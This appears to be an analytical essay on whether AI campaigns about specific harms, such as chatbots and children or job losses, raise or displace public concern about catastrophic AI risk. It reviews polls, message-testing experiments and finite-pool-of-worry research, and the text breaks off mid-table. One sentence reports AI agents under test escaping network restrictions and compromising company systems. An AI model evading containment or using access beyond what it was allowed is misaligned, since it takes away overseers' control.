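# How the framing of AI risk campaigns affects long-term concern about catastrophic risk

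## Specific harms, catastrophic risk and what counts as concern

AI risk campaigns seek public and political support for limits on artificial intelligence (AI). Many focus on harms that have already happened to identifiable people, such as a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot, or a job applicant rejected by a biased program. Others warn of catastrophe, meaning an attack that kills huge numbers of people, the loss of human control over machines more capable than their makers, or human extinction. Both kinds of campaign call for regulation, and some organisations run both.

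It is unclear how campaigns about specific harms affect concern about catastrophic risk over months and years. A parent who hears a great deal about chatbots and children may come to distrust AI companies in general and pay more attention to warnings about extinction. The same parent may instead conclude that AI is a child-safety problem and stop paying attention once a child-safety law passes. The question already matters for how campaign money is spent. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014 to steer technology away from extreme large-scale risks, launched a campaign in February 2026 that could cost up to $8 million (Hardin, 2026, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*). *'Protect what's human'* (Combs) describes the advertisements, which are about friendships, first dates and the hands that built America.

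No published study appears to have followed people after a campaign about specific AI harms to see how their views on catastrophic risk changed. The evidence has to come from experiments on AI messages, polls, and older movements that faced a similar choice of framing.

### Two messages and their frames

Communication researchers call this choice framing. Under the most widely used definition, which the political communication scholar Robert Entman gave in 1993, to frame is to select some aspects of reality and make them more prominent in a text, in a way that promotes a particular definition of the problem, a view of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. A specific-harm frame presents AI in terms of an identifiable harm happening now, while a catastrophic-risk frame presents it in terms of mass-casualty misuse, loss of human control or extinction.

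In December 2025 three child-safety groups (Heat Initiative, ParentsTogether Action and Design It For Us) released a video in which creepy-looking actors play real chatbots. Creative Collaboration's *Creepy chatbot PSA calls for AI regulation* (2025) reports that the chatbots had allegedly told young users how to harm themselves or how to hide an eating disorder from their parents. President Trump had just announced an order to stop states from regulating AI. Megan Garcia, whose son Sewell Setzer III died by suicide after an intense relationship with a chatbot on the platform Character.AI, blamed "powerful technologies designed to exploit their vulnerabilities for profit". She said more families would lose a child if Washington blocked state rules. The campaign's message contains all of Entman's elements. The problem is that children are dying, the cause is companies that sell untested products,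 the moral judgment is that doing so for profit is shameful, and the remedy is to let the states legislate.

ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, the home page of a group that campaigns in Britain, North America and Germany, structures its message differently. It presents the problem as an AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation, which could arrive before 2030 and which nobody knows how to contain. Its remedy is to prohibit the development of such AI everywhere, and readers can start by writing to their representative. The message has no villain and no named victim. Extinction could follow if *anyone* builds such an AI, so the page blames a race to build it and the lack of an agreement to stop that race. It makes its moral case through expert opinion and a comparison with nuclear war.

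A listener might learn from Garcia that particular firms behave badly and that a state legislature can do something about it this year. Someone listening to ControlAI might learn instead that the danger does not depend on anyone's bad character, and that a law in one state, or even one country, would not remove it. Garcia gives even a fully persuaded listener no reason to believe or doubt ControlAI's claims.

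A teenager's suicide after using a chatbot can support the case for a child-protection law, a change of course for the whole industry or a liability rule. In *When Big Tech Wins, Kids Lose*, on the website of the family-advocacy group Common Sense Media, young campaigner Samara G. describes a 14-year-old who took his own life after "falling in love" with an AI companion, and asks readers to oppose a federal ban on state AI laws. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future, a research project at Elon University, also starts from a 14-year-old's suicide, but argues that if developers cannot stop a chatbot from encouraging a boy to kill himself, they have little hope of controlling a system more capable than any human. The *People-First Chatbot Bill* from EPIC, a digital-rights group, treats harmful chatbots as defective products, like a charger that starts a fire, and would hold the manufacturer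 liable.

### The campaigns since 2023

The catastrophic-risk frame was the first to gain wide public attention. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. In May, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Critics immediately responded that this focus distracted from harms already occurring. In an August 2024 advertisement, the Future of Life Institute (2024) urged California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign SB 1047, a bill aimed at catastrophic harms from the largest models. The advertisement promised protection for the public and innovation but did not mention catastrophe. Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

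Late in 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gathered hundreds of well-known signatories for a petition to prohibit superintelligence. Within about four months it had launched Protect What's Human, its campaign about family and work, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. FLI's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) came out in March. In the autumn, Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* asked people to walk out on 20 October. Its partners included nurses, consumer advocates and AI-risk groups.

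Warnings of extinction have continued alongside campaigns about everyday family concerns. Groups that warn of extinction kept marching into November 2026, and FLI has used both frames within a single winter. Anyone who saw the family advertisements in 2026 had probably seen the extinction warning too, so a simple before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the effect of either.

### Five things that pass for concern

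Campaigners, pollsters and journalists use "concern" to mean at least five things: believing that a risk is real, worrying about it, ranking it high among problems, supporting a policy against it, and acting on it. A message can change one of these without changing the others.

Belief that a risk is likely and worry about it are the most closely related pair, but people can worry about a risk they consider unlikely, as many do about house fires. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys in which both experts and the public consider catastrophic AI risks unlikely, and polls in which around 60% of people are concerned about loss of control. From here on, "concern" refers only to how likely people think a risk is and how much it worries them.

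Salience is how highly people rank an issue among important problems, and AI's salience has lagged far behind concern about it. The clearest case is a survey that the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing professionals who work on AI safety, ran in June 2025 with about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic, count it among the polls that found roughly 60% of people concerned about loss of control, but respondents ranked AI as a lesser problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

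Newer American figures show the same pattern, though they come from two separate polls. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* records what Americans name when an interviewer asks for the country's most important problem without offering a list. In the autumn of 2026, 1% gave an answer in the category closest to AI, the advancement of computers and technology. Gallup's question is a demanding measure of concern, because an issue can matter a good deal to someone without being the one they name, and a respondent afraid of losing work to AI might say "jobs". The gap between the two polls is still very large after generous allowance for this.

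AI's rank among national problems is often confused with how people rank their worries about AI, but either ranking can change without the other. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports Seismic's finding that people put existential risk last among their possible worries about AI, behind job losses and the effect on human relationships. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, a policy group, found that 74% thought AI would become a more important political issue. This is a forecast and doesn't show which issues those voters themselves put first.

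Support for an AI policy is hard to interpret because people may have different reasons for it. Quinnipiac found that 86% of adults favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, while 73% were concerned about human survival. At least 13% therefore wanted the standards without reporting that concern. They may have been thinking of fraud or of their children. So a rise in support for AI regulation after a child-safety campaign would not, on its own, show any new fear of catastrophe.

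Support for a policy also depends on the alternative offered. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 63% chose a temporary ban on more powerful AI over no regulation, but 21% chose it over mandatory safety standards. Support can fall this way without any change in how dangerous people think AI is. The survey drew on volunteers from online panels, so the exact levels deserve some caution, but sampling does not explain a 42-point difference within one sample.

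The same wording can refer to specific harms or to catastrophic risk. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that in an October survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. ControlAI would read that as fear of runaway machines. But when Garcia endorsed FLI's campaign in February, she asked for AI to go "back under human control" and was talking about chatbots in children's lives. A respondent could have either in mind. Polls also disagree about who is worried. In the AP-NORC survey, people under 30 expressed more concern than those over 60, while in the AI Policy Institute's survey, the share more concerned than excited rose from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those 65 and older. The two surveys used different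 samples and questions. If a study measures "concern" one way before a campaign and another way after it, the results could show a rise or a fall regardless of the campaign's effect.

Action is the least common of the five. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reports more than 300 people at a march in February 2026 and hundreds at another in November. Enikos' *«Stop The AI Race»* reports about 150 people outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on 14 November, at a protest for a treaty between the United States and China. Actions that take less effort draw more people. ControlAI claims to have helped tens of thousands contact their representatives, and says its support from more than 125 British lawmakers came partly from thousands of messages. These are the group's own figures, and no outside count confirms them. Still, a few thousand committed people can reach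 a legislature while Gallup's figure stays at 1%, which is one reason to treat mobilisation and salience separately.

### Four hypotheses

The worry about displacement is that concern about specific harms will replace concern about catastrophe. The cleanest test would randomly assign people to see a child-harm message, an extinction message or nothing about AI, then ask all of them about catastrophe some weeks later. If displacement occurs, the child-harm group should end up less concerned than the group that saw nothing. If the child-harm message raises concern about extinction, but by less than the extinction message does, it is less effective at raising that concern but does not displace it. Ranking questions can mislead here because one item can rise only if another falls. A campaign that moves child safety up the list of AI worries may push extinction down it without making anyone less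 concerned about extinction.

The gateway hypothesis holds that campaigning on specific harms also helps to address catastrophic risk. In one version, people who hear about a chatbot that encouraged a suicide learn that developers do not control what they build, and infer for themselves that AI could cause a catastrophe. If so, people who saw the child-harm message should be more concerned about catastrophe than people who saw nothing, and the difference should last. Trippenbach and colleagues argue for a more modest version, in which mobilisation around everyday worries can raise AI's political salience and create demand for structural measures that would also reduce catastrophic risk. This could work even if nobody who joined over child safety ever thought about extinction, and the evidence for it would be in the laws that followed. A poll in which the same people worry about specific harms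 and catastrophe would not establish either version. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and such distrust could cause both worries without either one causing the other.

A narrow win is a law, ruling or company concession that deals with one specific harm and leaves catastrophic risk unregulated. The complacency hypothesis is that such a win reduces later demand for broader measures, because voters assume the government has dealt with AI or because activists stop campaigning. To find evidence for this, researchers would need to show that after a state passed a chatbot law, support for further rules, or donations and turnout, fell relative to similar states that passed none. The fall should be steepest among people who know about the law. Voters could demand less while staying as frightened as before, because they believe the government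 is now handling the problem, so a survey that measured only fear would miss the effect.

The fourth hypothesis, independence, is that the two concerns move separately. Worry about children would follow news about children, and worry about catastrophe would follow events such as the July 2026 incident, in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI got past network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Independence is the easiest of the four hypotheses to claim on poor evidence, because a small experiment can find no significant effect even when the displacement or gateway effect is fairly large. Only a large experiment, with an estimate close to zero and a narrow margin of error, would support independence.

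More than one of these possibilities can be true at once, for different measures or different people. A child-safety campaign might raise support for strict rules on all AI while leading people to rank extinction lower among their worries about AI. A law that satisfies the average voter could still leave a core of activists who want the next one.

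## Which harms move people to act

A campaign about children or jobs can change how people see catastrophe only if they respond to the campaign. Two recent experiments, one American and one British, tested which AI harms would make people sign a petition, write to a representative or take some other political action. Extinction was the least effective in both. The results differ on how effective job losses are, and neither experiment measured what people thought months later.

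### Eighteen messages ranked by Americans

Trippenbach and colleagues ran the American test on 20 and 21 October 2025 with 1,063 people from online survey panels. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

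The survey used maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), which asks people to choose between messages instead of rating them. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed a random four of the 18 messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. Forcing a choice prevents people from giving high marks to nearly every message, as they tend to do when rating messages one at a time.

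With 1,063 people answering 15 questions of four messages each, there were 63,780 showings in all, or about 3,543 for each message. The simplest way to score a message is then:

(times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) ÷ times shown

Scores would range from −1, for a message that respondents chose as worst every time it was shown, to 1, for a message they chose as best every time. A message chosen as best and worst equally often would score 0. If a message was shown 3,543 times and chosen as best 1,200 times and worst 600 times, its score would be (1,200 − 600) ÷ 3,543, or about 0.17. Chance would move that score by only about 0.02 either way, or slightly more because each person made many of the choices. A test of this size therefore measures precisely which messages people prefer over others.

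The scores only compare the messages with one another. Respondents chose one best and one worst message in every question, so the 18 scores average zero however persuasive the messages were as a group. Answers to policy questions also depend on the alternatives offered, as the AI Policy Institute's questions about a temporary ban showed.

Messages about jobs had the highest average score, and messages about children also did well. Scores varied least among the three messages about children, which suggests that the theme works however a campaigner words it. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored modestly. Respondents were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk scored lowest.

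Weapons that could kill huge numbers of people are also a catastrophic risk, so the test did not show that Americans were turning away from catastrophe in general. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that security worries at the time helped the weapons messages, which appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Even so, campaigners who want to talk about catastrophe could conclude from these results that weapons are an easier subject than the end of humanity.

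Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. One mental-health message described an AI therapist that left the speaker doubting what was real, and respondents disliked it so much that it lowered the theme's average. Without it, the average was zero. Existential risk also had only three messages, and better-written ones might have scored higher. However, Trippenbach and colleagues report that a message's theme mattered more than its technique, meaning whether it stated a risk plainly, appealed to consensus or told a story.

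The result also varied across groups, although their abstract calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". The theme ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, and worst or second worst among most other groups.

Average scores are a poor guide to which messages might draw people into a movement. Suppose respondents chose one message as best 1,000 times and as worst 1,800 times, giving it a score of about −0.23. A message chosen 300 times each way would score zero and rank well above it, even though respondents chose the first as best more than three times as often. Protest groups depend on small numbers of committed people, such as the few hundred who marched in London in 2026, and a message that puts off most listeners might still recruit those people.

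Trippenbach and colleagues looked for the people most likely to act, using Seismic's separate survey in five countries. Respondents placed themselves between pairs of opposed statements on 15 questions, and a clustering program sorted them into 20 groups. Two groups stood out both for their concern about AI and for voting and civic action. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI heavily and fear for their own jobs. "World Guardians" are older and better off, feel fairly safe at work, and worry about society at large, and 57% are concerned about AI making decisions in warfare. Nobody asked these respondents to choose among the 18 messages, so it is unknown whether the World Guardians would have put extinction last.

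### The British trial

In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, ran a preregistered, randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology founder on the forum LessWrong, reports the results. Participants read about AI harms, and the Lab then measured their willingness to act. On its index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

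The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the Lab gave the leading harm that number and scaled the others to it. Scores scaled this way don't show how large the effects were. Suppose they measure how much each text raised willingness to act compared with reading nothing. If the environmental text raised it by 5 percentage points, extinction's score of 14 means a rise of 0.7 points, so no message does much and a campaigner loses little by choosing extinction. If the environmental text raised it by 30 points, the same score means a rise of 4.2 points, and the choice of harm matters a great deal.

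A quarter of the sample signed the petition, which shows that people were willing to take a real, if easy, action. But that figure covers everyone in the trial, so it does not settle whether campaigns should lead with local harms. The case for doing so depends on whether people who read about the environment signed more often than people who read about extinction.

The number of people in each group matters too. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a Manifund funding proposal that the Lab's director wrote before the trial, describes a plan to split the sample between eight conditions. If the final trial kept eight equal groups, each had about 430 people. With a quarter of each group signing, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly six percentage points between any two groups. The difference between 100 and 14 may well represent a larger gap than that, but the difference between 58 and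 38 may not.

The LessWrong post is also a second-hand account, and it misreports a paper by Trippenbach and colleagues that anyone can check. It gives the last of their three psychological barriers as extinction leaving no survivor to root for, but the paper's third barrier is that people struggle to relate the danger to their own lives. The post also credits Seismic with finding that concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years, while Trippenbach and colleagues, who draw on Seismic's survey, describe that concern as steady at around 60%. The trial's scores may still be right, but they deserve less weight than figures from the Lab itself would.

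*Monthly contestation updates* (2026), the Contentious Politics of AI Network's newsletter on opposition to AI, reports that AI-enabled warfare (robots and drones without meaningful human oversight) caused the greatest concern in recent Social Change Lab research. It concludes that warfare is the harm most likely to set off protest. If this is the same trial in which environmental harms most increased willingness to act, that conclusion does not follow, because the harm that worried people most was not the one that made them most willing to act.

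The LessWrong author argues that events outside the survey confirm the ranking. PauseAI, an international group that campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. But signing a petition takes a minute, whereas marching through London takes most of a day, so it would be fairer to compare petitions with other easy actions. By ControlAI's own count, far more people have contacted their representatives through its campaign than have joined any march.

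The scale of local organising is better evidence of which harms move people to act. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, more than 800 community groups in 49 American states are fighting data-centre projects. Their members object to higher electricity bills, water use and noise. Many would presumably be satisfied if the developer built somewhere else, which would do nothing to restrain the AI systems that run in the data centre. Environmental harm may therefore be the best issue for drawing people to local meetings, but a weak one for building demand for rules on AI itself.

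### Why job losses rank differently

Job losses led the American test but scored only 58 on the British index. The simplest explanation is that the two studies tested different sets of harms. Trippenbach and colleagues did not test an environmental message in America, and environmental harm ranked first in Britain. The British index had a score for relationships but none for children and AI companions. The only comparison possible in both studies is between jobs and extinction, and jobs ranked higher in both.

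Worry about jobs may also be slow to lead to political action. King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* reports that 69% of British workers are worried about the economic impact of AI job losses, so a middling score for jobs does not mean Britons are relaxed about them. In the American focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to political action. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position.

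For the American ranking, Trippenbach and colleagues set out to learn which message would make people most likely to act, but they also describe respondents as choosing the most compelling one. A message about lost jobs can strike someone as true and important without giving them anything to do about it, so it could rank first and still produce fewer signatures than a message about a nearby data centre.

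A larger study by Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) is consistent with this. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and recorded signatures on Change.org petitions as well as opinions. They found widespread pessimism about AI's effect on the labour market. Yet they began by observing that AI has not become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies, although earlier technological upheavals often led to political conflict.

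National circumstances may also explain some of the difference. Trippenbach and colleagues think inflation and living costs made the jobs messages more effective in the United States. Testing this would require showing people the same messages, including an environmental one, in both countries at the same time.

### Three explanations for extinction's low score

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that extinction messages fail because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers that have no connection to their own experience. They draw these explanations from research on other subjects and acknowledge that applying them to AI is "inferential". Their message test did not measure any of the three. Each explanation predicts a low score for extinction messages, so the score cannot show which of them is right, or whether any is.

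The argument about death draws on terror management theory, which holds that people reminded of their mortality defend their self-esteem and existing worldview and push the reminder away. If so, people would notice a slogan such as "everyone dies" and then reject it. But messages about children did well in a country where focus-group participants kept bringing up the deaths of two teenagers, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine. The theory could still hold if people shrink only from thoughts of their own death, but messages about weapons of mass destruction, which threaten the listener's own life, outscored those about existential risk.

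Some evidence also suggests that people can listen to an extinction message without rejecting it. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026), the audience's median estimate of the probability of existential risk from advanced AI, if its development went unimpeded, rose from 50% before a talk and discussion to 70% afterwards. Estimates moved most among people who knew least about the subject. But the audience had chosen to attend an event about extinction, so people inclined to avoid the topic were probably absent. That objection applies less to Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with 10,800 Americans and Britons, cited in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, in which existential-risk narratives also raised concern about catastrophe. Extinction messages may be better at changing beliefs than at producing action, which the theory,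 as Trippenbach and colleagues apply it, does not predict.

The second explanation is that people cannot picture how fast AI might improve, especially if AI systems begin to improve themselves, so a sudden takeover feels unrealistic. Psychologists have found that even highly educated people underestimate growth, and this bias could well make extinction seem further off than it is. But forecasts of mass job loss also depend on rapid progress, and job loss still ranked first. To test the explanation, researchers would have to measure how much each person underestimates growth and check whether those who underestimate it least respond most to extinction messages.

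The third explanation, personal relevance, fits the winning themes best, because most adults have worked and many have children, while nobody has experienced an AI takeover. However, its scientific basis, the self-reference effect, is a finding about memory. People remember information better when they connect it to themselves, but this doesn't establish that they are also more likely to sign something.

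The American results only loosely fit the idea that people respond most to harms that affect them personally. People aged 65 and over with adult children responded most strongly to the messages about jobs and children, although many of them had presumably retired. Non-parents ranked the message about children second. In a Clearer Thinking survey covering 16 concerns about AI, people worried more about effects on society than on themselves, by about half a point on a scale from 0 to 5, though just over half reported equal concern for both. People evidently respond to harms to others, provided they can imagine those others.

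Trippenbach and colleagues consider an awkward case, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which they credit with changing opinion and policy even though the nuclear war it depicted would also have been unprecedented. They argue that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had made the danger familiar, and that millions of people remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. But most of the film's American audience had seen those cities only in photographs and newsreels. If pictures can make a danger feel personal, a film or news story might do the same for AI, and extinction's low score would reflect the circumstances of 2025 rather than human nature.

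### Anger and the missing culprit

The British trial suggests another possibility, that extinction warnings do badly because they usually give people nobody to blame. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that anger was the only emotion that predicted action, and people need someone to be angry with. They can blame the owner of a data centre or the manufacturer of a chatbot that encourages a suicide, but a warning that superintelligent AI could end humanity, whoever builds it, doesn't single anyone out. In the trial, people were also readier to act on harm that was happening now and on harm to others, especially those they felt responsible for.

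People already have someone to blame. A focus-group participant from Illinois told Seismic that the rich and the "tech bros" building AI see only dollar signs. Diffusion.Au's *UK AI Compass* quotes a former teacher in Lancashire: "It's for those people up there, it's not for us." A campaign could direct that resentment at companies racing to build a technology they know is dangerous. This would give the extinction message the culprit it lacks. Neither experiment appears to have tested this.

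Existing distrust could also explain both the anger and the willingness to act. Someone who already distrusts technology companies may get angrier when reading about them and be more willing to sign a petition, even if the anger itself has no effect. Social Change Lab expected something like this result. Nine months before the trial, a writer from the Lab put grievance first among five ingredients of a successful movement in Waging Nonviolence (2025), describing it as a sense of shared injustice.

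*Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair et al., 2025) tested 17 interventions, each targeting a particular psychological mechanism, on 7,624 people. Stressing social relevance did most to get people to share articles and petitions. Getting them to think about the future did most to encourage donating, volunteering, and individual changes such as driving less. The best message therefore depended on the intended action. The effect of thinking about the future also suggests that people can be moved to act on a distant danger.

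If the same held for AI, petition signatures would be a poor guide to which message brings in volunteers, and the harm that ranks highest in a quick survey might not be the one that sustains a movement. It may not hold, however, because climate campaigners can draw on decades of public familiarity with their subject that AI campaigners lack.

### From a choice on the day to later concern

Several of these researchers work for organisations that campaign or advise campaigners. Two of the American paper's four authors work at the Seismic Foundation, one at the agency Blue State and one at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The four present the message test as validating an argument they had already made from theory and polling. Their conclusion also supports work that marketing people are well placed to do. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a shift among AI safety advocates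 towards social media videos for a mass audience, after a decade in which donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars mainly on influencing elite institutions.

Social Change Lab told potential funders that it wanted evidence AI safety campaigners could use immediately. Its founder had worked extensively with the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and the Climate Emergency Fund was among its recent donors. These ties are relevant because environmental harms came first in the Lab's trial. Preregistration and random assignment make it harder for researchers to steer a result, but researchers still choose the texts. In its proposal to Manifund, the Lab acknowledged that the project could fail because messages that work in controlled settings might not mobilise anyone outside them.

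Neither ranking measures how concern about catastrophe changes. Someone who picks a jobs message over an extinction message might still believe that extinction is likely but see no use in signing a petition about it. People can also support rules that would reduce the risk of catastrophe without fearing it themselves. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that respondents supported six AI policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks.

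Even if researchers interviewed everyone in the American test again, they could not tell which theme had a lasting effect. Each respondent saw 60 messages, counting repeats, with an average of ten from each theme. If someone later became more or less afraid of extinction, researchers would not know whether the messages about jobs, children, weapons or extinction were responsible, because that person had read them all in the same sitting. The design that Social Change Lab proposed is better suited to measuring lasting effects. If each group read about only one harm, the Lab could return months later and ask the people who had read about data centres or lost jobs how likely they think an AI catastrophe is.

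## Whether worry about one AI harm displaces worry about another

In June 2023, weeks after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, the editors of *Nature* urged readers to focus on present harms instead of a future doomsday. "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive," they wrote. A former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk responded in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) by asking why people should not care about both. *Big Bang, Low Bar* also notes that within a week of the editorial, the *Washington Post* ran a similar piece about elite universities and the "AI apocalypse". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords also called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer problems such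 as cyber attacks and child abuse material.

These critics feared that talk of extinction would reduce concern about present harms. Campaigns that lead with harms to children and jobs could have the reverse effect, reducing concern about extinction. Most of the research was designed to test the critics' claim, and its results may not apply to the reverse effect.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also examines each step of the critics' argument separately. Critics pointed to hype, investment and the prominence of technology executives in the debate. Each of these supports their case only if talk of extinction caused it and it drew effort away from present harms. The first step is doubtful for investment, because the release of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the fear. The paper does accept that extinction talk could distract people to some extent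 if it is very abstract, concerns only systems that do not yet exist and explicitly plays down current harms.

### The finite pool of worry

The best-known psychological reason to expect displacement is the "finite pool of worry", the idea that as people worry more about one risk, they worry less about another. The Association for Psychological Science credits the term to Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer, who described the effect in 1991. Weber (2006), in *Experience-based and description-based perceptions of long-term risk*, applied the idea to climate change and warned that raising concern about global warming carelessly could lower concern about other risks. This would matter because, as Weber argues, people who are not alarmed by a risk do not take precautions against it.

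The rival hypothesis is "affect generalisation", in which fear of one threat spreads to others. *Unveiling the global nexus*, a study of pandemic fear and climate change, compares the two hypotheses. A frightening campaign about chatbots should reduce some other worry if worry is finite, but should increase other worries, perhaps including worry about extinction, if fear spreads.

Even if people have a finite pool of worry, concern about another AI harm would not necessarily reduce concern about extinction. Someone newly worried about chatbots might worry less about crime or the cost of living and remain just as afraid of runaway AI. One AI worry would displace another only if the two competed more closely with each other than with the person's other worries.

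### Climate worry during COVID-19

The pandemic let researchers test the hypothesis, because a large new threat arrived suddenly in countries where many people already worried about the climate. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Respondents rated the seriousness of climate change in four ways, and three of the ratings did not change significantly. The fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Agreement that climate change was real and caused by humans rose very slightly. After three months of lockdown, 55% of respondents considered climate change the bigger threat to the world, while 33% chose COVID-19.

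Over the same period, people in Britain talked about the climate much less, although their beliefs about the danger barely changed. The share of the country's geolocated tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year to February 2020 to 0.064% from March to August.

Evensen and colleagues had no comparison group that lived through those 14 months without a pandemic. Youth climate strikes, Australian wildfires and a British commitment to net-zero emissions all happened between the two surveys, and could have offset any drop in concern caused by COVID-19. They doubt this, partly because only 3% of respondents said that they or a family member had joined the strikes. The surveys also measured beliefs about the threat more than how worried people felt, and the researchers recommend that later studies measure emotion more directly.

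Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) examined worry and attention separately in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, using surveys from the United States, Italy and China along with news articles and tweets. A 2020 poster on the project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, lists about 15,000 survey responses collected over time in six cities, another 5,000 from a representative American sample, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. As worry about COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. They concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention, but that evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited.

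The poster went further and claimed that "worry begets worry". The regression tables for the preprint, also called *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, support this less strongly. The researchers estimated how respondents' answers changed with the logarithm of daily COVID-19 cases. The coefficient was 0.06 for worry about the economy, which the pandemic was damaging, but only 0.01 for worry about the climate. For worry about terrorism it was 0.001, too small to distinguish from zero, although the poster had reported that terrorism worries rose too. The tables are good evidence against a large displacement, but they only weakly support the claim that worry spreads to unrelated threats.

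Other findings give some support to the idea that worry is limited. Tweets about the climate became less negative, and contained less fear and anger, as COVID-19 cases and deaths rose. People may have become calmer, or the mix of people tweeting about the climate could have changed. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of stress among young people, calls the evidence mixed and cites research in which climate worry fell during armed conflicts. It also suggests that pressing daily concerns may dilute climate anxiety, especially among people facing serious adversity. A parent who has just lost a job might therefore worry less about extinction than the average survey respondent.

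Climate change is also an old worry. Evensen and colleagues suggest that it may have become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry, since beliefs tend to settle as people become familiar with a subject. The idea that AI could cause human extinction reached a mass audience only in 2023. Concern about it may be less settled and easier to displace, so the pandemic results could make AI worries look more stable than they are.

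If attention is limited but worry is not, a successful child-safety campaign could leave people just as afraid of catastrophe but less likely to think or talk about it. A survey that measured only how likely people think extinction is would not detect this change. Campaigners might notice it first, through fewer letters to representatives or a smaller crowd at a march.

### Three experiments with headlines

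The largest direct test on AI is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The two University of Zurich political scientists ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about existential risks from AI, another read five about immediate risks, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read none. To produce the texts, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not distort the results.

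Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. "Capability" meant how likely they thought AI was to cause a harm or be capable of causing it. "Likelihood" meant how probable the harm was within ten years, and "impact" meant how significant it would be if it happened. After Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi recognised that the capability question might mix up likelihood and impact, and in Study 3 they asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

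The table shows the effects of the existential-risk headlines compared with no headlines. The adjusted p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large by chance if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested. Researchers conventionally treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| What participants rated | Study and scale | Effect in points | Adjusted p-value |
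|---|---|---|---|
| Capability for existential harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| Capability for existential harm | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability for existential harm | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability for immediate harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| Capability for immediate harm | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability for immediate harm | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
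| Likelihood of immediate harm | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
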